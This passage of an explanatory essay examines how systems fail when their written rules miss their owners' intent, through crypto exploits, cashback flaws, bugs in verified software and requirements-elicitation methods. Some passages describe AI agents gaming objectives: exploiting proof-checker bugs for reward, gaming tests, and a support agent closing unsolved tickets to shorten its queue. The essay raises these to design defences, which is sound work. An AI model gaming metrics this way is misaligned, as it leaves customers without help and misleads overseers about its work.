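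The government argued that anyone who pressed the "borrow" button implied that their collateral was valuable. Judge Subramanian answered that the platform itself measured the collateral, so Eisenberg had told it nothing false. Mango had no terms of service, and the button could as easily have been labeled "access collateral". The judge found no evidence that borrowing there created a duty to repay.

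Prosecutors appealed in December 2025. According to DL News, they argue that the ordinary meaning of "borrow" includes an intention to repay, and that the judge ignored Mango's user guide, which included instructions for borrowers to pay interest and keep a measure of their account's health above zero until they had repaid the loan. They also argue that the software was not a special case, because banks use programs to approve loans too, and people could change or pause Mango's program, as they did in response to Eisenberg. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

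The user guide, which predates the loss, is strong evidence of what Mango's owners wanted. Even without it, few people would believe that they meant to let one user take everything and leave. But the wire fraud charge depended on whether Eisenberg had deceived anyone, and a court can find no false statement even when it is sure that the owners never meant to allow what he did. An acquittal on this charge therefore does not show that Eisenberg used Mango as its owners intended.

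The judge found that Eisenberg had manipulated the price of MNGO. As the law firm WeirFoulds stresses, the judge did not endorse the idea that code is law, which would entitle people to do whatever code permits. Another law firm, WilmerHale, suggests that prosecutors might be able to charge the manipulation in another district. In its view, what a platform's software allows can help determine what its users may expect of one another, but it could not excuse Eisenberg's trades on other platforms, which affected a wider market.

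### Tectonic and the reversal of a blockchain

Tectonic is a lending platform on Cronos, a blockchain with close ties to the exchange Crypto.com. Users could borrow against Tectonic's own token, TONIC, which few people traded. The Block's *Cronos says $9.2 million remains unrecovered after Tectonic exploit, chain rollback* (2026) reports Cronos's finding that on 30 August 2026 an attacker drove up the price of TONIC and, about ten minutes later, borrowed $120.4 million in nine markets against the inflated collateral. Wise (2026), in *Crypto.com-promoted Tectonic forces Cronos to halt, rewind*, cites the researcher Weilin Li, who compared the method to the one used at Mango.

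Mango had lost its money almost four years earlier, and the case had gone to a widely reported trial, so Tectonic's designers should have been able to foresee the danger. They may have overlooked it or knowingly accepted the risk. Wise notes that Tectonic listed only two sources for the price of TONIC, one of them Crypto.com. More sources might have made the price harder to move, but Eisenberg had moved the price in the Mango case by trading on three platforms. A cap on total borrowing against a thinly traded token would address the false assumption more directly, because it limits the loss however high the price goes.

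Cronos's team identified the attack after about 36 minutes. The validators, who run the computers that confirm transactions, then stopped the blockchain and restored it to the last block before the attack. The Cronos team said this reversed about $111.2 million. The other $9.19 million had already moved to other networks, where Cronos's validators had no control over it. Cronos resumed about 11 hours after the attack began.

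The rollback erased 1 hour and 54 minutes of history, including transactions that had nothing to do with Tectonic. Someone who had sold a laptop for Cronos tokens in that time would have lost the payment without getting the laptop back. Cronos Network (2026) called the halt an emergency action by validator consensus to protect users. In the later account, the Cronos team described a hard choice between protecting the funds at risk and preserving finality, users' expectation that a confirmed transaction stays confirmed.

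White, in *Crypto.com-affiliated Cronos blockchain halted after Tectonic theft*, reports the criticism that the halt showed how little Cronos deserved to be called decentralised or unchangeable. Others thought it wrong to stop an entire blockchain because of a flaw in someone else's lending platform. These critics did not necessarily think the attacker deserved the money. They could be certain that Tectonic never meant to make such loans and still believe that Cronos had promised never to undo them. The dispute was over the intent behind the blockchain, which its users could reasonably interpret in more than one way.

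### Cashback that survives a refund

The cashback flaws that Rashid and Rath found come from the interaction of two reasonable rules, the shop's on returns and the card issuer's on rewards. Suppose a card pays 5% and, like issuer B's, fixes the reward when the billing cycle ends. A customer buys a $400 coat on 28 March, receives $20 when the cycle ends on 31 March, and returns the coat on 10 April. The shop and the issuer have both followed their rules, but the customer keeps the $20 after returning the coat.

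The shop decides how long customers may return goods, while the issuer decides when a reward becomes final and learns of a refund through the payment network. Neither company wrote the combined rule, and a reviewer who read only one company's rules might find nothing wrong with them. Rashid and Rath add that in many organisations the people who control reward logic are closer to marketing than to security engineering, so a security reviewer may never look at that logic.

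Rashid and Rath define reward abuse as using legitimate accounts and valid transactions to extract money "beyond the platform's intended design". They exclude bargain hunting that stays within the published terms. To apply this definition, they had to know what each issuer intended, although they were only its customers. The three issuers with robust programs show that the rule was familiar in the industry and that software could enforce it. Issuer A's flaw was the most clearly confirmed, because its vendor acknowledged it after Rashid and Rath reported it through a private bug bounty program.

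Issuer F, which pays rewards before it can deduct refunds, is harder to judge. The company may have overlooked customers who take the money and stop using the card, or it may have decided that quick rewards attract enough business to cover the occasional loss. In the second case, the program works as its owners want. The records of purchases, rewards and refunds fit both explanations, and only someone at the company could say which is correct. The six accounts were the ones Rashid and Rath held, so the sample does not show how common either situation is.

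The sums are small and the fix is ordinary. Rashid and Rath recommend that issuers link each reward to its purchase, deduct it in proportion to any refund, and let the balance fall below zero if the customer has already spent the reward. A bank can make these changes to its own program without needing a network of strangers to agree.

### Intent that people settle after the harm

In these cases, people worked out much of what the system was for only after the exploit. A table that lists one root cause per incident treats that purpose as if everyone had already agreed on it. Mango had a written guide on repayment but, as the judge noted, no rule against manipulating the price of collateral. The DAO's creators had described a single share for each investor, but they had also told everyone to disregard any description outside the code. Contracts between people also leave gaps, but these systems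 moved the money before anyone could argue about how to fill them.

Statements that people make about intent after an exploit deserve some suspicion, because those who lost or gained money have a reason to describe the rules in their own favor. Evidence from before the exploit is more reliable, even if nobody wrote it as a statement of intent. For example, the token cancellation in The DAO's code and the solvency checks in Euler's older functions show what the developers were trying to prevent. The developers wrote both before they had anything to gain by misrepresenting their intent.

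It can also be unclear whose intent matters. The DAO's programmers, its investors and the other holders of ether all had a stake in the July 2016 decision. The other holders had never invested in the fund, but they cared whether Ethereum would keep its records fixed. Tectonic's lenders wanted their money back, while the users whose unrelated payments disappeared had good reason to oppose that. An investigator who asks only what the developers meant will miss these conflicts, and a better description of the lending rules would not have resolved them.

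Knowing the intent also doesn't restore anything unless someone has the power to act on it. On Ethereum and Cronos, the people running the networks had that power. Wise reports that Cronos has 33 invitation-only validators, and White thinks the halt was relatively easy because there are so few of them and Crypto.com controls many. Euler's developers agreed that their users should have the money, but they needed the attacker's cooperation to return it. Classifying losses only by the cause of the flaw would group Tectonic and Euler together, although Tectonic was without most of its money for hours and Euler for weeks.

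The same limit applies to AI agents that act outside a test environment. A developer who finds that an agent has misunderstood its task can stop it and restore the files it changed, but cannot recall a payment that has reached someone else's bank or make people forget an email. The $9.19 million that left Cronos could not be recalled for the same reason, although by then everyone knew the loan had been a mistake.

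### Whether published rules should bind their authors

There is a serious argument for "code is law" even for people with no sympathy for thieves. An author who publishes rules invites others to rely on them. If the author may later replace those rules with an unwritten intention, users cannot know which rules apply, and the author can enforce the text when it is profitable and appeal to the intention when it is not. Courts recognise a version of this problem in ordinary contracts, and often read an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it. Authors who expect to be rescued from their mistakes also have less reason to write carefully.

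Cronos's history supports the concern about power. Wise recounts that in 2021 Cronos "permanently" destroyed 70 billion of its tokens to make the rest scarcer. In March 2025 it recreated them through a community vote, against heavy opposition, with the help of validators it controlled. Anyone who had bought tokens because of the promised scarcity had relied on a published commitment that those in charge overrode. The reversal of the Tectonic loans helped victims of a theft, but it depended on a similar concentration of power.

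Still, the argument is about binding authors to what they wrote, and the people who lose money often wrote none of it. The money taken from Euler and Mango belonged largely to users who had lent or deposited it, and most of The DAO's investors had no part in writing its code. Holding these users and investors to the text would punish them for failing to find a flaw that the programmers had also missed. The argument fits cashback better, since the issuer writes the reward rule and bears the loss. A customer who keeps a reward after an honest return, under terms that do not mention refunds, has a reasonable claim to it. Someone who buys and returns goods every month only to collect the reward has a weaker claim, because they have not relied on the rule for any purpose it was plausibly meant to serve.

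Publishing the code also gives users less notice than the slogan implies. Anyone could read The DAO's code before investing, but very few readers understood what would happen if a contract requested a second split during the first. Such an exploit usually works because other users have not noticed that it is possible, so it is odd to say they consented to it. The prosecutors in Eisenberg's case add that Mango's users were dealing with a program that people controlled and could pause. Nobody there had given up human judgement in favour of code to the extent the theory assumes.

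The case for holding authors to the text of their rules is therefore strongest when other people have relied on a rule in good faith. It gives little support to someone who has searched the rule for a result those people would reject. This condition also limits how far the argument applies to AI. Users do not normally rely on a training reward function, so a developer who finds a loophole in one can rewrite it and retrain the system without betraying anyone's trust. A published code of conduct for an AI system is different, because users may rely on it when they decide what to entrust to the system. If the developer explained away every surprise by appealing to what the writers really meant, those users would have little to rely on.

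## Verified software: the errors left when code is proved to match its specification

Formally verified software comes with the precise specification that investigators of exploits usually lack. Its developers state mathematically what the program must do and prove that the code does it for every possible input, and a program called a proof checker confirms each step. A completed proof removes almost all implementation errors from the code it covers. Verified software is therefore close to a natural experiment, because any remaining failure must come from the specification, the assumptions about the program's environment, the tools, or code outside the proof.

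### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that keep copies of the same data on several servers. Protocols for this are hard to get right because messages can arrive late, twice or never. The team read the code and specifications, wrote tests and used a fuzzer, a tool that subjects a program to unusual inputs and conditions. In more than eight months, they found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols.

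| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Chapar's algorithms need a reliable network, but its servers used one that can duplicate messages, so an old update could overwrite a newer one |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the prover crashed, IronFleet's build tool could report any program as verified |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request only once |

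The IronFleet specification bug matters because clients resend a request when they get no answer. The server recognised repeats, but the specification did not require it to. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch the feature off, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the gap and did not consider it a bug. They had promised "linearizability", a standard guarantee about the order of operations, which in their understanding does not cover repeats. Although the term has a mathematical definition, the two groups still disagreed about what the system should guarantee its users.

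Neither specification bug made the existing servers misbehave. The 11 bugs in the connecting code were more harmful, and nine of them could crash or hang a server, but they are harder to classify. Each can be seen as a false assumption about the verified code's surroundings, but most can also be seen as ordinary coding errors in a part that nobody verified. The study is therefore good evidence that proofs work for the code they cover, but weaker evidence that the remaining bugs come from specifications that fail to capture intent.

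For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled 555 bug reports from one year of four unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs. They warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems have far more features and users. In a mailing-list post, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) objects that a fair comparison would give every technique the same resources. A team that put the resources needed for a proof into testing might have removed the protocol bugs too.

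### Two sound proofs and a gap between them

WPA2 is a security protocol for Wi-Fi. When a device joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point, a "handshake" that gives them a fresh encryption key. After receiving message 3, the device replies with message 4 and installs (starts using) the key. It then encrypts each packet with the key and a packet number that starts at zero and goes up by one each time. If a number is reused with the same key, both packets get the same mask over their data, and someone who captures them and can guess the contents of one can read the other.

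In *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, Vanhoef explains how an attacker can force a device to reuse packet numbers with the same key. The attacker stops message 4 from reaching the access point, which then sends message 3 again. The device installs the same key a second time and resets the packet number to zero.

Researchers had proved in 2005 that the handshake keeps the key secret and confirms the identity of both sides. Others had proved the encryption secure as long as no packet number repeats under the same key. The attack contradicts neither proof. The handshake proof did not cover when a device should install the key, so it did not rule out installing the same key twice. Only the handshake could ensure that packet numbers would not repeat under the same key, but nobody had required it to. According to Cryptography Engineering's *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), people had studied the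 two components closely, but apparently nobody had studied them together.

Windows and iOS were not vulnerable to this attack on the handshake because they violated the standard by rejecting a repeated message 3. They would have failed a check that tested only whether programs followed the specification, even though the violation made them safer against this attack. Both were still vulnerable to a related attack on another handshake.

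Vanhoef and Frank Piessens proposed countermeasures, then in 2018 found ways around them and proposed better countermeasures. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (2020) describes the first formal model detailed enough to reproduce the attack, and proves that certain countermeasures stop it. A proof could therefore cover the missing property, but researchers produced one only after someone had found the attack by other means.

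### A wrong specification beside correct code

Cryspen publishes libcrux, a partly verified cryptographic library. In February 2026, one of its researchers, Bhargavan, wrote in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that nobody had yet found a bug in the library's verified code. Symbolic Software, an auditing firm already in dispute with Cryspen, soon reported three in *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) (CE Labs is the firm's name for Cryspen).

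The simplest of them concerns ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on encryption keys that is meant to withstand quantum computers. To save space, ML-KEM shrinks numbers below 3329 to d binary digits and later expands them. To expand x, a program multiplies it by 3329, divides by 2^d and rounds to the nearest whole number. The usual way to round is to add half the divisor before dividing and then drop the remainder, so the program should add 2^(d−1). The specification instead used 1664, which is half of 3329 rounded down. That number is correct for shrinking, where the divisor is 3329.

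| d | x | Result under the specification | Result under the published standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 832 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2496 | 1665 |
| 10 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

The code followed the standard, so only the specification was wrong. Symbolic Software argues that even a finished proof would have been against the wrong definition, but correct code cannot match this specification, so a real attempt at the proof would have failed and exposed the mistake. Nobody made one, because the build settings made the checker accept the relevant proofs without checking them, while the project's documentation listed them as complete. The error lasted about 18 months.

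The two sides agree more than their tone suggests about where most bugs occur. In *Verification Theatre*, a paper from Symbolic Software, Kobeissi (2026) counts 13 flaws in libcrux and a related library, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. Bhargavan reports that in nine years of HACL*, an older verified library used in Firefox and Linux, the developers twice found errors in the specifications. Users more often found errors in the unverified supporting code, about 1,800 lines compared with 245,000 lines of verified source.

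### Proofs written by AI

AI systems now write verified programs too. Lean (2026), from the team behind the Lean proof checker, reports that a general-purpose AI rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean's language, passed the test suite and proved the code correct. The theorem it presents is that compressing any data up to a size limit and then decompressing the result gives back the original.

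Most people would expect more than that from a correct compression program. A "compressor" that returned its input unchanged, paired with a decompressor that did the same, would satisfy the theorem, though the tests would presumably catch a program that crude. The theorem also doesn't cover files that the program did not compress itself, including malicious files made by an attacker.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes an attempt to break a verified program by fuzzing it. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation so that the AI agent running the attack would not learn of the proofs and give up early. After 105 million fuzzing runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the verified code and two bugs outside it. One was in the part that reads archive headers, for which nobody had written a specification.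 A 156-byte archive that claimed to hold several exabytes made the program run out of memory. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program depends on.

Proof checkers can also be wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrates a bug, present in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, that let a very short bogus proof of the theorem pass. An AI system rewarded for each accepted proof could learn to exploit a bug like this, much as coding agents game their tests. Lean has several independently written checkers, and running a proof through more than one makes it less likely that a single bug will let an invalid proof pass.

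Other proofs are openly narrow. Runtime Verification (2026) proved that the code that unpacks incoming data in Android's Binder driver never panics (stops with a fatal error), whatever bytes a program sends it. This matters because attackers control those bytes on three billion devices, but code that never panics could still unpack every message wrongly.

### Writing intent in a form that people can check

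In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) argues that as AI writes more code than anyone can review, people need help stating what the code should do. Someone who asks a program to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 might want 1, 2, 3, 4 or might want 1, 3, 4, with both 2s gone. A computer can check a program against either reading, but only the user knows which is right. Lahiri therefore considers the central bottleneck to be validating specifications, more than generating or checking code.

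Software can partly check whether a specification captures intent by scoring it against examples of inputs with their correct outputs. The specification is sound on those examples if it accepts all the correct outputs. Its completeness is the share of deliberately altered outputs that it rejects. Lahiri applies this to an AI-written specification for finding the elements two lists share. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no duplicates, and expert reviewers had rated it "strong". The corrected version also requires the result to include every shared element. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the original specification would accept a result containing only 2, while the corrected version would reject it because 3 is missing.

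| Output | Original specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 (correct) | Accepts | Accepts |
| 2, 5 | Rejects | Rejects |
| 2, 2, 3 | Rejects | Rejects |
| 2 | Accepts | Rejects |

The original is sound here but rejects only two of the three wrong outputs. It would accept an empty list too.

These scores are only as reliable as the examples, which also come from somebody's idea of what the program is for. If no example included a customer who removes an item after claiming a discount, the shop's faulty rule could score perfectly. Lahiri acknowledges that assembling enough examples is hard, and that the altered outputs should resemble mistakes people and AI systems make.

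A system called TiCoder generates several candidate programs, searches for inputs on which their outputs differ, and prompts the user to say whether a proposed output is right. For instance, the user might have to decide whether the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 have one 2 in common or two. In a study of 15 professional developers working on small benchmark problems, the share of correct judgments about AI-written code rose from 40% to 84% when they used TiCoder. The method depends on differences among the candidates, so if every candidate let the customer keep the discount, TiCoder would not prompt the user about it.

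Lahiri's other early results are encouraging but limited in the same way. Language models wrote conditions from plain-language descriptions, and the conditions caught one in eight real bugs in a collection of Java projects. Another system produced verified code for reading 20 network formats from the text of internet standards, which already described the formats in detail.

In *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025) ask the user to confirm a statement of what the code should do, written in a restricted language that resembles English. Their tool then checks AI-written code against the statement. On 21 computer-setup tasks, it verified 83% of the correct programs and caught 92% of the incorrect ones. They expect the confirmed statement to admit some programs the user would reject. A request to create a file, for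 example, may not mention who owns it or who may read it, and users who have not thought about permissions would see nothing wrong with the statement.

### Policies that a fuzzer can test

*Anota* lets developers annotate a program with their security rules, so they need to write much less than a full specification. A rule might forbid the program to open files outside one folder, or to write a password anywhere before scrambling it. A fuzzer then runs the program on many inputs, and a monitor reports any violation.

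The developer can state such a rule without knowing how the program might break it. In the paper's opening example, a developer writes a filter to block certain web addresses, but a fault in Python's standard library lets a blocked address through if it begins with a space. An annotation that forbids contact with those sites catches the violation because it applies to what the program does, not to how the filter works.

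To test the tool on known flaws, one of the researchers spent ten working days annotating 47 vulnerable applications, knowing the type of flaw in each but not the details. After up to 24 hours of fuzzing per application, the tool found 43 of the flaws, and in one program the same annotation also exposed a way round the official fix. Two of the four misses needed an unusual configuration or sequence of steps. The other two happened because the annotator did not know the intended policy. In one case they did not recognise password login to an account with full privileges as the problem, and in the other they did not understand the application's permissions well enough to write a useful rule.

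The researchers also spent about an hour per application annotating popular Python projects, and found 22 new vulnerabilities. Seventeen have received identifiers in CVE, a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. In a separate study, 11 students annotated six unfamiliar applications, and their annotations caught the target flaw in 55 of 66 attempts. Seven of the 11 failures involved the same missing permission check. *Anota* concedes that such a flaw is a poor target for the tool, because a developer who knew the check was needed could simply add it.

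That concession limits what the results show about intent. Annotations help most when a rule is easy to state but hard to enforce along every path through a program. Six of the 22 new flaws wrote sensitive information to log files, which almost every developer already knows is wrong. None of the 22 is listed as a fault in the rules for prices, payments or refunds. Many would not count as logic flaws under OWASP's rule of thumb, because any outsider can recognise them, and most look like errors in implementing rules that nobody disputes. To catch the discount flaw, someone would have to write an annotation saying that an order must still exceed 100 at payment, and anyone who thought of that would probably fix the code instead.

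### Whether proofs move the error or shrink it

The bug counts give little support to the view that verification only moves mistakes from the code into the specification. Specification errors were a minority in the three distributed systems, in libcrux and in HACL*, and most errors came from code that nobody had verified. Fonseca and colleagues explain that a fault in verified code can survive only if the specification or the tools contain another fault that hides it, and two independent mistakes rarely match in this way. The wrong constant in libcrux did not match any mistake in the code, so a real proof attempt would have revealed it.

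But the two mistakes are not always independent. A developer who believes that shoppers never remove items will probably put that belief into both the specification and the code, and the proof will succeed. The same could happen when one AI model misreads a request and then writes both the specification and the program. Having a different person or model write the specification would help only if they did not make the same mistake.

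The other view is that verification shrinks the problem, because people can inspect a short specification more easily than a long program. This is most convincing when the purpose is much simpler than the mechanism. For compression, one line can describe what thousands of lines of code must do. It is less convincing for WPA2, whose standard runs to more than 3,000 pages. Rules on refunds or taxes may also be almost as long as the programs that apply them, because they consist mostly of exceptions.

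Omissions are harder to find than errors, even in a short specification. Fonseca and colleagues write that the missing rule about repeated requests in IronFleet's specification was not obvious to them at first, even though they were looking for faults. They built a tool that searches for such gaps by disabling random pieces of a program and running the verification again. If the damaged program still passes, the specification does not require whatever the disabled piece did. Finding the IronFleet gap this way took between 18 and 8,015 attempts on average, depending on which part of the program the tool searched. People who write objectives for AI systems could test them similarly, by deliberately spoiling a good solution and checking whether its score falls.

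This kind of test can reveal a case missing from the specification only if the programmers happened to handle that case in the code. IronFleet's developers had built protection against repeats, so the test could disable it. The shop's code never rechecked the basket, so disabling parts of it would not reveal the case of a customer who puts an item back.

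## Elicitation: methods for finding missing requirements, and tests of them

If neither the shop's code nor its specification covers customers who put items back, somebody has to think of that case or hear about it from someone else. Requirements engineers call this work elicitation. Some methods start from a stated goal and search for ways it could fail, while others try to draw out what people know.

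Van Lamsweerde, in *Risk-driven Engineering of Requirements for Dependable Systems*, traces many missing requirements to a natural tendency to imagine systems in which everything goes well. An instruction to an AI agent can have the same weakness. Suppose a company tells an agent that handles customer support to keep the queue below 20 open tickets. The company wants customers to get help quickly, and in its experience a short queue means they do. But the agent could also shorten the queue by closing tickets without solving the customers' problems.

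### Obstacle analysis

An obstacle is a condition that could occur and would defeat a stated goal. *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (van Lamsweerde and Letier, 2000) sets out a systematic way to search for obstacles. In one example, a journal wants reviewers to return their reviews within four weeks. The goal fails if a reviewer has the wrong deadline in mind, never receives the request or cannot open the file.

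The result depends on which goal the analyst examines. For the literal instruction, the obstacles are conditions that make the queue long, such as an outage that brings in hundreds of complaints. Closing unsolved tickets is not among them, because it makes the queue short. The analyst therefore has to ask why the company wants a short queue. Van Lamsweerde and Letier's method encourages this question, since it links each goal to the broader goals it serves. Here the broader goal, G, might be that every customer who asks for help has a solution within two days. In their notation:

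Asked ⇒ ◊≤2d Solved

The arrow means the rule holds at all times, and ◊≤2d means "at some point in the next two days". The analyst then negates the goal, G, which fails if a customer asks for help and has no solution after two days.

To find what could cause this, the analyst works backwards through the domain assumptions, K. Suppose one of these assumptions is that nobody works on a problem unless it has an open ticket. A problem will then stay unsolved if it never gets a ticket or if its ticket closes too early. The analyst looks for causes of each. For example, a ticket might close too early because the agent closes it or merges it with another customer's ticket.

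An obstacle O must be possible given K and, together with K, must imply that G fails (O, K ⊢ not G). A list of obstacles is complete if K guarantees G when none of them occurs. This completeness is relative to K, so if the analyst does not know that spam filters block some of the agent's replies, a list can pass the test and still omit that obstacle.

In van Lamsweerde's method, the analyst next assesses how likely each obstacle is and how severe its consequences would be. The last step is to resolve the obstacles that matter, which usually means adding or changing requirements.

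| Obstacle | How likely | Consequence | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent closes a ticket before anyone solves the problem | Very, because it shortens the queue | The customer gets no help | Let only customers and staff close tickets |
| The web form rejects a valid request | Rare, unless the agent can edit the form | Nobody learns of the problem | Keep the form out of the agent's control |
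| An outage brings in 500 tickets in an hour | A few times a year | Many late replies | Allow four days after an outage |

The responses in the top two rows change who controls something, so that the obstacle can no longer occur. The response in the bottom row weakens the goal. Van Lamsweerde and Letier also describe adding a goal that limits the damage, such as having staff contact customers a week after closing their tickets and reopen any that remain unsolved. In *Integrating Exception Handling in Goal Models*, Cailliau and van Lamsweerde call resolution a crucial step. Resolving one obstacle can also create others. If only customers and staff can close tickets, many satisfied customers will not bother, and the agent may pester them until they do. The analyst then has to repeat the steps.

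Past experience is a poor guide to how likely an obstacle is for an AI agent, because optimisation can lead the agent to conditions that were rare before. It is safer to treat every obstacle that improves the agent's score as likely, even if no human employee has ever caused it.

The same procedure would have exposed the shop's discount flaw, but only if someone had written down the assumption behind the rule, which was that customers buy the basket that earned the discount. Negating that assumption gives the case of a customer who changes the basket after earning the discount.

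### Attackers, misuses and hazards

Obstacles can arise without anyone wanting the system to fail. In 2004 van Lamsweerde adapted the method to security by adding anti-goals, which are the goals of an attacker. For example, someone attacking the support agent might want a refund that the company does not owe. The analyst breaks an anti-goal into the steps an attacker would need, then looks for requirements that would block one of them. Attack trees, which Schneier described in 1999, have a similar structure, with the attacker's goal at the root and different ways to achieve it on the branches.

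A misuse case tells one such attack as a story. Ordinary use cases describe how someone gets a useful result from a system, while misuse cases describe how someone harms it. One for the support agent might run as follows:

1. The queue holds 15 tickets. A customer opens ten more about a single parcel.
2. The queue reaches 25, above the agent's limit.
3. The customer offers to withdraw the ten tickets for a $50 refund.
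4. The agent pays, and the queue returns to 15.

The standard template for misuse cases also lists "capture points", where the system could prevent or detect the misuse. The company could detect duplicate tickets at the first step and require evidence for a refund at the last step. The story shows that outsiders can exploit an incomplete objective even if the agent never looks for a loophole itself.

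The safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed another method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), for accidents that can happen even when every component works as designed, as the A320's braking logic did at Warsaw. The analyst lists the losses people want to avoid, such as a customer going without help, and draws a diagram of who controls what and what feedback they receive. For each action a controller can take, the analyst considers four ways it could be unsafe.

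| How an action can be unsafe | Example for the support agent |
|---|---|
| The controller does not take it when needed | The agent does not pass a report of a dangerous product to staff |
| The controller takes it when it causes harm | The agent closes an unsolved ticket |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent closes a ticket before the refund goes through |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The agent blocks new tickets during an outage and leaves the block in place |

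The diagram can be as useful as the table. It would show that the agent receives feedback on the number of open tickets but not on whether customers still have their problems. A better instruction alone would not provide that feedback.

*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026), describes how Doshi and colleagues adapted STPA for AI agents that use tools. The analyst first identifies everyone the agent might affect, directly or indirectly, and asks what each of them values. For a calendar agent, values such as privacy and timely communication lead to requirements about what the agent may reveal and whom it must notify. These requirements become rules that software can enforce, such as sending a notification after every change to an event. Doshi and colleagues checked such rules by having a program search short sequences of actions for violations.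 They left studies with developers and tests in real workflows for later.

### What the experiments measured

Most controlled comparisons concern security, and most judge a method by the number of threats its users find. The best-known is an experiment by Andreas Opdahl and Guttorm Sindre (2009) with 63 students. *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen) reports that the students found more threats with attack trees than with misuse cases but did not prefer either technique. Opdahl and Sindre did not assess whether the threats were correct or relevant. In a doctoral thesis that reviews such experiments, Labunets notes that the students had about ten minutes of training in each technique and 30 minutes to find threats.

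*Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting* reports a repeat of the comparison with practitioners at their workplace, who spent about two hours on the task. They too tended to find more threats with attack trees, but they found more threats from earlier stages of development with misuse cases, which may matter more than the total for finding missing requirements. The table below adds three other comparisons. Scandariato and colleagues summarise two of them, and the third comes from a master's thesis, *Comparison of i\*-based and Use Case-based Security Modelling Initiatives* (2012).

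| Misuse cases compared with | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack trees | 63 students | More threats with attack trees |
| Attack trees | Practitioners | More threats with attack trees, but earlier-stage threats with misuse cases |
| Diagrams of malicious activities | 75 students | No significant difference in performance |
| Misuse case maps, which add the system's structure | 33 students | Equal numbers of threats, but more countermeasures with maps |
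| Secure Tropos, which starts from goals | 50 students | No significant difference in threats, but a difference in countermeasures |

Small changes in an experiment can reverse its result. Labunets ran two experiments, with 28 and 29 students, to compare a method based on diagrams with one based on tables. The diagram method was better for finding threats in one experiment, but the table method was better in the other once the analysis accounted for the quality of the threats. An earlier experiment with 15 students and 25 professionals found that participants considered methods that start from threats easier to use than those that start from goals. This counts slightly against obstacle analysis, which starts from goals, though ease of use is a weak indicator of how many problems a method uncovers.

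Comparing two methods also doesn't show how much both miss. Scandariato and colleagues measured this for STRIDE, a Microsoft method that supplies checklists for six kinds of threat, such as impersonation and tampering. Over three years, 57 students used it to analyse an online publishing system. In the first two years, ten teams each spent 25 hours on average, finding about 21 valid threats and overlooking about 39. Across the whole study, teams missed 64% to 69% of the threats.

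These figures probably understate the problem, because the researchers counted a threat as overlooked only if it appeared in the checklists that the students already had. The students generally did not realise how much they had missed. Teams that rated the search as difficult found more threats, but teams that spent longer on it did not.

The analysis still seems to have helped. In the third year, the teams wrote security requirements before and after using STRIDE. Although the instructions asked for requirements on authentication (how the system confirms who someone is), every team initially assumed that some form of it existed. None mentioned who could delete information. After using STRIDE, they required passwords that are hard to guess and sessions that expire. But the study had only four teams and no control group, so a second look without STRIDE might have produced some of the same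 improvements.

There is less evidence for obstacle analysis itself. Van Lamsweerde and Letier demonstrated it on London's ambulance dispatch system, whose failures were already public. This shows that the method can describe real failures, but analysts who know how a system failed may find obstacles they would otherwise have missed. In *Generating obstacle conditions for requirements completeness*, Alrajeh, Kramer and colleagues report that the formal techniques for finding obstacles either have limited applicability or take a lot of effort.

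The number of threats a method finds is also a poor measure of how well it finds missing intentions. Ten ways to steal a support worker's password would count as ten threats, while the discovery that a ticket can be closed without the problem being solved would count as one at most, and perhaps as none, since it needs no attacker.

### Knowledge that people leave out

If someone in the company already knows about an obstacle, there may be no need to search for it. *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023) describes two kinds of tacit knowledge, which people use without stating it. Experts leave out what they consider common sense, and they have skills they cannot consciously explain. A support manager who never says "Don't close unsolved tickets" probably considers it common sense. An experienced worker who can tell from a short message that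 a customer is about to leave may be unable to say how.

People can usually leave common sense unstated because the listener fills the gaps, as in Schneier's coffee example. Speakers also cannot easily notice what they left out, because an assumption that has never failed does not feel like an assumption, so asking the manager "Is there anything else?" is unlikely to help.

Different techniques get at different parts of this knowledge.

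- **Interviews** can turn a general rule into a memory of a particular case. An analyst might ask the manager to describe a day when the queue was short but customers were unhappy.
- **Observation** helps with skills that people cannot explain. An analyst could watch staff handle tickets and note when they depart from the written procedure.
- **Scenarios** give people a sequence of events to react to. The manager could go through what happens when a customer says a replacement part will arrive next week.
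- **Prototypes** let people object to something specific. The company could run the agent on last month's tickets without sending its replies, then show staff which tickets it would have closed.

The prototype suits an AI agent particularly well. Staff may not think to mention that tickets should stay open while a customer waits for a part, but they will probably object when they see the agent close one. However, the prototype covers only situations that arose last month, and staff will notice problems only if they examine the right tickets.

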